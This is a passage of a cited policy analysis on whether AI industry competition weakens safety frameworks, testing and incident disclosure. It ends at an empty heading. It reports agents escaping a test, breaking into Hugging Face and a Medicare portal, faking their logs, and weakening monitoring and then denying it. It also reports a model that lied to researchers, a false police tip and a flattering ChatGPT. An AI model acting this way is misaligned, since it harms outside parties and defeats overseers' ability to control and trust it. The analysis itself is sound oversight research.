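A few days before OpenAI revised its framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4, while some testers of a new model in 2025 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

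OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. In the new framework, it adds that its tests had to keep up because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run. Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests, and human experts do slower work afterward if the internal safety group asks for it. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report, describes the greater reliance on automation as a way to speed up product development. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the framework came soon after the reports of shorter reviews.

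A shorter test may be as good as a longer one, but outsiders don't have the data to compare what the old and new methods catch. Unless the newer methods were much better, a problem that took two months to find in GPT-4 could easily escape a test lasting a few days. The account of shortened testing is some of the most direct evidence that a developer traded a safeguard for speed because of competition, although it depends on anonymous sources.

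Several companies also became slower to publish system cards, which report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said the early release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had skipped its tests for dangerous capabilities. If he is right, xAI ran the tests but did not report the results when it released the model.

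A missing system card is easier for competitors to notice than a skipped test, so they could copy this kind of cut directly. Three cases occurred within five months, but the timing alone can't show that one omission led to the next, and Google and OpenAI each gave a reason that had nothing to do with the other company. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told Goldman and Kahn that the emerging pattern showed "voluntary commitments only go so far".

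### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. On February 24, 2026 it replaced the whole document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, makes its commitments about delay depend on competitors:

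| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic leads:** it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| **Competitors are careful:** it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
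| **A competitor has a better safeguard:** Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily to delay |

A highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic doesn't define "significant lead".

The important gap in Anthropic's promises is that it doesn't commit to delay when a careless competitor is close behind or ahead. Its position then resembles that of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which can take only as much care as its lead allows. The first promise also requires clear evidence about what competitors will soon build, and companies often keep their strongest models to themselves. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

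Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

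In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons that have less to do with competitors. Its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies gave no clear answer, and by the time these finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Some planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

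Williams and Freund also mention that, under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar effect, in which a firm that can't ignore bad news has less to gain from looking for it.

On February 10, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the company's new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals. However, the company had already begun publishing reports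 on the risk of sabotage by its models, without waiting for one to cross the threshold.

The rewrite weakened commitments to future safeguards but didn't lower any then in use. For instance, security against theft by state-level hackers went from a commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. The policy also added a public list of safety goals and Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover some unreleased models. Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company wouldn't keep.

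They also think Anthropic had let people believe its promise was firmer than the footnote made it. Readers still disagree about what the company had promised. In an older description of such policies, developers delay "if needed". One participant in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* finds it strange to read this as a promise that lapses whenever other groups don't delay.

Other revisions have both strengthened and weakened safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stronger protections against weapons misuse but narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its filters. Between April and July 2026, it updated its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times. In the latest version, Anthropic states that it would "strongly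 consider" pausing even where its commitments don't require it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, gained the power to request outside reviews. But Anthropic also reduced the number of staff who must see unredacted Risk Reports, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth.

### A disputed rule at OpenAI

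A company can loosen its safeguards by interpreting its rules generously instead of rewriting them. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) that its framework requires at that level. If so, OpenAI may also have broken a new California law, SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

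OpenAI denied breaking its rules. It said the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so.

The text of the April 2025 framework somewhat supports the critics' reading. It requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of models with High cybersecurity ability, with no condition about autonomy. That condition appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk that a model combining hacking skills with long-range autonomy might get around OpenAI's own monitoring. If the safeguard has no purpose without that risk, as one can argue, OpenAI should have written the condition into the requirement.

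OpenAI released the model on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so the companies were competing closely, but this doesn't establish that competition affected how OpenAI interpreted its rule.

### The allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI had loosened its self-harm safeguards twice to keep users engaged. They said OpenAI originally instructed the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024, shortly before launching GPT-4o, instructed it not to leave the conversation. In February 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and instead told the model to take care in risky situations.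 The Raines also alleged that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o before a competing announcement from Google.

In November 2025, OpenAI filed an answer denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had been at risk for years, that he had violated its terms of use by getting around its protections, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had ruled on the allegations by then.

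The allegation about testing would closely fit the first link of the scenario, because it involves a specific competitor and a launch date. The changes to the guidelines are harder to interpret. A monopolist would also want users to spend more time with its product, so a wish for engagement isn't necessarily a response to competition. There is also a safety argument for continuing the conversation, since a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. Whether the new guidelines were weaker depends on how well the model handled such conversations, which the parties dispute.

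### A lost contract and a rush of downloads

Customers sometimes ask for fewer restrictions. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios reports that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

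Anthropic clearly lost business by refusing, which created an opening for a competitor. Whether OpenAI lowered its standards is less clear. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Even if the critics are right, OpenAI was responding to what the customer wanted after Anthropic had refused, rather than matching a rival's weaker safeguards.

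In the days after the refusal, Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts. The department wanted fewer limits, but some consumers apparently liked a company that imposed them. This is evidence that restraint can win customers, though it is limited because a download may bring in no money and the dispute gave Anthropic a lot of free publicity. A company that spends an extra month testing a model is unlikely to get the same reward, because extra testing is harder to understand from a headline than a refusal to build autonomous weapons.

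### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

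The decision is strong evidence that competition does not always override safety. OpenAI had been releasing models quickly, and it expected this one to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. It gave up a launch weeks away and told the public why. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Some circumstances made the decision easier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, so it already had something new to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company was also under scrutiny because some of its agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, so another incident would have been damaging.

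A model that lies to its users and exceeds its permissions is a bad product, and businesses that rely on it would soon notice, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. The decision is weaker evidence of how the company would handle a defect that mainly hurts outsiders and that customers don't mind.

### Safeguards that spread

Anthropic argues that its safety framework started a competition among AI companies to improve their safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Some companies also introduced filters, like those Anthropic had built, to stop their models from helping people make biological weapons. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to have such frameworks.

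Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but OpenAI's documents partly confirm it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. This acknowledgment is better evidence that one company followed another than two similar changes a few months apart would be. The same framework contains the exception for careless rivals, so competitors can push a company toward stronger safeguards in some ways and weaker ones in others.

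Governments also put pressure on companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and some that published later probably did so more because of that promise than because of Anthropic's example. Laws now also set minimum requirements. OpenAI covers legal compliance in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and continues to use its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

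Cost may explain which safeguards spread. Anthropic says it introduced its protections against weapons misuse at a reasonable cost, and other companies partly copied them. It stopped promising the much more demanding protections that it might not be able to afford alone. Its new commitment to match a competitor's better safeguards applies only if they cost about the same or less. This evidence suggests that a race to the top can spread cheap improvements but is less likely to spread those that would put a company far behind its competitors.

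### Grades from a critical institute

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

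The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally near certain danger thresholds, and that some cited conditions about competitors. The reviewers called this "moving goalposts". The Future of Life Institute reported that no company got more than a C- for existential safety, which concerns the risk of losing control of very capable systems.

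The low grades partly reflect a strict standard, because the institute has long demanded drastic action against catastrophic AI risk and several of its reviewers share its concerns. They also reflect how much each company disclosed, because the reviewers relied largely on public documents and a survey. Four companies didn't answer the survey, including the three that failed. Mistral objects that the method penalises developers who publish their models for others to adapt, even though customers can add the safety controls they need to those models.

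Four leading companies weakened similar pledges, as the third link predicts, but they kept noticeably better grades than several competitors. If rivals simply copied the least careful firm, those differences should have shrunk. The index can't show why the pledges changed, and the companies also shared some pressures that didn't come from each other's conduct, such as unclear thresholds and governments that had become less interested in safety rules.

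### Cause or excuse

A rival's conduct causes a company to cut a safeguard if the company would otherwise have kept it. If the company would have cut it anyway, the rival's conduct is an excuse that makes the cut easier to defend. The company would give the same reason in both cases, so it helps to check whether a rival had moved first.

| Change | Announced or quiet | Reason given | Had a rival moved first? |
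|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic widens its exception, October 2024** | Quiet: a footnote, not in the change log | Its own added risk would be small | No sign of it |
| **OpenAI adds an exception, April 2025** | Announced | A careless rival could raise the overall risk | Anthropic had a similar exception |
| **OpenAI exempts most fine-tuned models, April 2025** | Quiet: a footnote, not in the announcement | None in the footnote | No sign of it |
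| **OpenAI shortens testing, by April 2025** | Quiet until the press reported it | More efficient testing | Sources cite competition in general |
| **Anthropic narrows protection against insiders, May 2025** | Announced in its log | Insiders add little to the risk | No sign of it |
| **Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026** | Announced | Competition, unclear thresholds, slow governments | Only in policy: OpenAI had its exception |

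The most revealing evidence about the last of these changes is Anthropic's own statement that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". So no particular cut by a rival can have caused the change. At most, Anthropic acted on what it expected rivals to do, as firms do in most of the formal models. An expectation can be a cause, but it is also a convenient explanation, because a company can always say it expects the worst, and outsiders can't check that as they could check a rival's release.

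Two details suggest that competition was more than an excuse for Anthropic. It promised to raise its protection again if every highly capable competitor proved careful, which a company that only wanted fewer obligations had no need to do. It also gave reasons besides competition, which a company looking for someone to blame might have left out. However, the promise requires nothing of Anthropic until all those competitors improve, and Anthropic dropped the old threshold just when it was becoming difficult to say that its models fell below that threshold.

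OpenAI's exception is easier to judge because it is only a permission. To use it as written, the company would have to announce the change and show that a rival released a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Outsiders could then compare OpenAI's change with the rival's release. Shortening tests or interpreting a rule generously leaves no such public record. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like its Risk Reports. Such a company would be following Anthropic's text, regardless of Anthropic's motives.

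## What AI companies disclosed about defects, and when

Outsiders usually learn about a defect only after something has gone wrong and someone has decided to disclose it, whereas anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework. Several such cases became public in 2025 and 2026. Most involve agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned of its role | Who noticed first |
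|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT flatters its users** | From April 24, 2025 | Some doubts before launch, clear by April 27 | April 27–29 | April 27–29 | A few testers, then users |
| **OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face** | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | Hugging Face |
| **An OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal** | June 19, 2026 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | OpenAI |
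| **An Anthropic model sends police a false tip** | July 2026 | Within about two months | After about two months | October 9 | Anthropic |
| **Other misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents** | Mostly May and June 2026 | Varied | Varied | 19 cases by October 16 | Mostly OpenAI |

### A version of ChatGPT that flattered people

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged rash decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI says that the results of its usual tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the update. A few expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

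OpenAI's main failure was in testing, because none of the checks it used to approve a release measured flattery. It began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release and publicly explained the problem in detail that week.

OpenAI thinks the defect in its update came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. El and Zou's models similarly became less honest by learning to please an audience. OpenAI's users complained within days, which shows that customers can notice some defects, but the company had already released the update to all of them.

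### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, with some of their safeguards deliberately switched off. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

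Hugging Face detected the intruder and disclosed the attack on July 16. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face also told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about strange activity in its own systems prompted OpenAI to investigate. A day later, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that both companies might be investigating the same incident. It then told Hugging Face, and told the public on July 21.

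So OpenAI disclosed its role one day after recognising it. The slow part came earlier. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, lists signs that it had missed or underestimated:

- In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
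- On July 5 staff found that agents had taken control of a server used in the tests. They shut it down and told the company that made its software about a flaw, but the tests resumed on July 7.

The agents broke into Hugging Face within a week of the restart. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages, and acknowledges that some early signs could have triggered a faster response. The case is closest to not testing, since OpenAI had evidence of a defect and didn't investigate it far enough. It also resembles the Boeing case, in which different people knew different parts of the problem.

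In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and didn't mention these earlier signs. Whether that description was misreporting depends on what the people who wrote it knew about the events of May and June. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but a hurried reader could conclude that OpenAI had caught the break-in itself. The next paragraph credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack. Overall, the disclosure looks honest but slow, since the most embarrassing facts came out five weeks after the first ones.

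OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research prototype and its derivatives on July 25, and it tightened its research systems even though this slowed its work. Fortune (2026) reports that less than a month after the disclosure, OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had crossed a critical safety threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had better security. Its choice to disclose that Astra had crossed the threshold suggests that it was not trying to hide its models' dangers.

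### A breach that Australia learned about in September

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It retrieved public and non-public files, and nobody in Australia noticed. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information, and one minister called what it did access "not particularly sensitive".

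Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct how the breach was disclosed. OpenAI found the breach while searching the records of "billions" of past agent runs, and its security team had documented it by August 12. The company waited another 29 days before emailing the agency responsible, Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff didn't see the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

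Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI took "way too long" and notified the government in an unacceptable way. But in the released messages, officials also worried that OpenAI would go public before the government was ready, so the last two weeks of public silence may have suited the government too.

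OpenAI didn't know about the breach until August because it hadn't checked its records closely enough. It knew by August 12 but didn't tell the victim until September 10, though staff may have spent part of that time confirming what had happened. In a reasonably honest email, OpenAI explained that a model had accessed internal files, and it offered a briefing. The government wasn't confident that it understood the agent's actions until officials held a technical briefing with the company on September 22.

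Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that OpenAI's agents may have compromised three government systems besides Medicare. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking. It may have chosen not to, or it may not have known.

### Anthropic's report and OpenAI's list

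Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's July announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This may be a small example of unraveling, or the attack may have prompted both companies to search their own records. Either way, the disclosures are some of the better evidence that competitors can follow each other toward more openness.

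On October 9, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

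In September, OpenAI introduced a policy for tracking and disclosing rogue AI behaviour. By October 16 it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). On October 20 it described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, which a company concerned only with its image would probably not have admitted.

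The list of 19 published cases is incomplete, however. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may be based on different definitions, and OpenAI may have been preparing to publish more cases. But if the 19 cases are among the more than 80, the public knew about fewer than a quarter of them in mid-October.

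### Investigators who could not ask everything

OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine how the agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. The groups found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, a finding OpenAI had little commercial reason to want published.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures".

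The company decided which questions METR and Redwood could ask, so outsiders know a lot about what the agents did in early July and much less about why staff let the tests continue. Nothing suggests that METR or Redwood falsified their reports, the way many factory auditors in Gujarat did.

OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike help its outside lawyers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that putting lawyers in charge of an investigation can keep its findings secret. OpenAI did publish a detailed technical report, but outsiders can't tell what it left out.

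### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require large AI developers to report some incidents.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| **What companies must report** | "Critical safety incidents" | The same | "Serious incidents" |
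| **How fast** | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **To whom** | The Office of Emergency Services | The Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

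California and New York define four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: someone is hurt or killed because a person stole or tampered with a model, or because the developer lost control of it, or a catastrophic risk materializes. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased.

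A California emergency official testified on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack did not meet this definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think this is less clear. The exception for tests meant to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, because this test was meant to measure hacking skill. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and they thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to establish. Evidence that agents had faked their logs came out in late August, after the official testified, and it strengthens the case for deception.

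None of the other incidents in the table clearly qualifies either. Nobody was physically hurt in the Medicare breach or by the false police tip, and neither incident obviously involved deceiving the developer. Flattery isn't covered. The best candidate is the agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then denied it, which fits the wording about deception almost exactly. But OpenAI would have to report it only if it also showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, and OpenAI makes the first judgement about that.

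The EU's rules are somewhat broader. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to obeying the Act, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as such a breach. But the Act applies to models on the European market, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover an internal prototype.

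Faster deadlines would have changed little at Hugging Face, where OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of recognising it, but they would have mattered for Medicare. If the Medicare breach had been reportable and the reporting period had started on August 12, the deadline would have been August 15 under New York's rule and August 27 under California's, both well before September 10. These incident rules require a developer to report to a regulator but not to tell the victim, although data protection and other laws sometimes require that too.

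The required reports also contain very little. Under the California statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, they must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Large developers must separately send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Companies can submit both kinds of report confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so a customer may never see them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

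Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps. SB 53 prohibits AI developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. It covers reports to a manager, the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. SB 53 would have done little for an employee who wanted to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, because the breach was minor and the law doesn't cover reports to foreign governments. More general California law protects employees who report ordinary legal violations to American authorities.

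New York's act has no whistleblower rules, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. In August 2026, the EU began protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel.

### Two lawsuits in November

On November 12, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, in a California court. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they allege that the companies knowingly build systems they can't control and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), the suit seeks to block the companies from developing AI models.

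Much of the groups' evidence consists of the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements make it hard for a company to claim that it didn't know about the danger. But they are weak evidence of concealment, because the companies published them. They also don't establish that any particular company took too little care.

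The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. The state blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the state proves that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and containment were false, this would be a rare case of misreporting among these incidents.

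The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the attorney general wants a court order against the alleged practices, repayment of money people lost, and $2,500 per violation.

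OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. It cited its technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organisations, its stronger safeguards and its new disclosure policy. It also said the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations in either suit.

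In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges most of the early warning signs cited in California's complaint. But OpenAI describes the attack as the result of a rare combination of events, while California calls it entirely foreseeable. Neither document is good evidence about competition, since a company may put speed ahead of safety because it wants to grow, not because it fears a particular rival.

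### The open firm looks worst

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is self-serving, but voluntary disclosure really can make a company look more dangerous for searching its records thoroughly and publishing what it finds. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents. The first searches all its records, finds 80 and publishes them. The second searches a tenth of its records, finds eight and publishes four. The first company appears 20 times as dangerous, although both had the same number of incidents.

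Incident counts are almost useless for comparing companies unless the companies also publish how many agent runs they searched and how thoroughly. Eighty incidents in two billion runs would be one in 25 million, while 80 in a thousand would be alarming. Severity matters too, since breaking into a company's servers is worse than submitting a tip that ends up in a spam folder. A company with no published incidents may have safer agents, use fewer of them, or not have looked for incidents.

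Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. OpenAI's experience only partly fits this. The most serious accusation against it concerns an attack that Hugging Face had already made public, so OpenAI couldn't have avoided scrutiny by staying quiet. But OpenAI itself supplied the figure of more than 80 incidents that features prominently in California's complaint. Competitors will have noticed this as they decide how hard to search their own records.

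A company that has already disclosed a lot has a reason to want a law that makes its rivals do the same. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The request may be sincere, but it would also serve the company's interests, because regular reports from every developer would show whether OpenAI's record is unusual.

A duty to report what a company finds can discourage it from looking, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts. Arnold and Llerena therefore want lawmakers to set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by assessing risks carelessly. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that governments learn about new dangers without punishing the firm that searched hardest.

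## What staff, executives and experts say

Policies and incident reports show what AI companies did, but rarely why. Outsiders mostly have to learn about motives from what people tell them, and those who know most about a decision often care how it looks. Outside experts have less at stake, but they also know less about the decision.

### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

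The panel considered 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as before, and then assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest average severity:

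| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Competitive dynamics** | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Power centralization** | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| **False information** | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

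"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its exact rank means little, because the averages are almost the same. In the last column, pragmatic efforts cut the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half, but cut it by only about 40% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralization. The experts seem to think that racing is one of the easier dangers to reduce. However, the researchers deliberately kept their description of these efforts short, so the experts may have imagined quite different measures.

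Only 68 panellists claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. When everyone on the panel picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five chosen most often. Its high severity score may partly reflect the views of specialists.

The panel agreed more about who is responsible for the risks than about how severe they are, and disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. For most risks, the experts reached a consensus that developers of general-purpose models are highly or primarily responsible. The researchers counted a responsibility rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and over 60% were exactly on it. The experts gave similarly high ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable but gave them much less responsibility.

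The respondents are risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and such experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company, so few are likely to have seen a release decision from the inside. The questions were also about future harm. The survey is good evidence that specialists take racing seriously, but it can't show whether any company has dropped a test because of a rival.

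### The petition and the resignation

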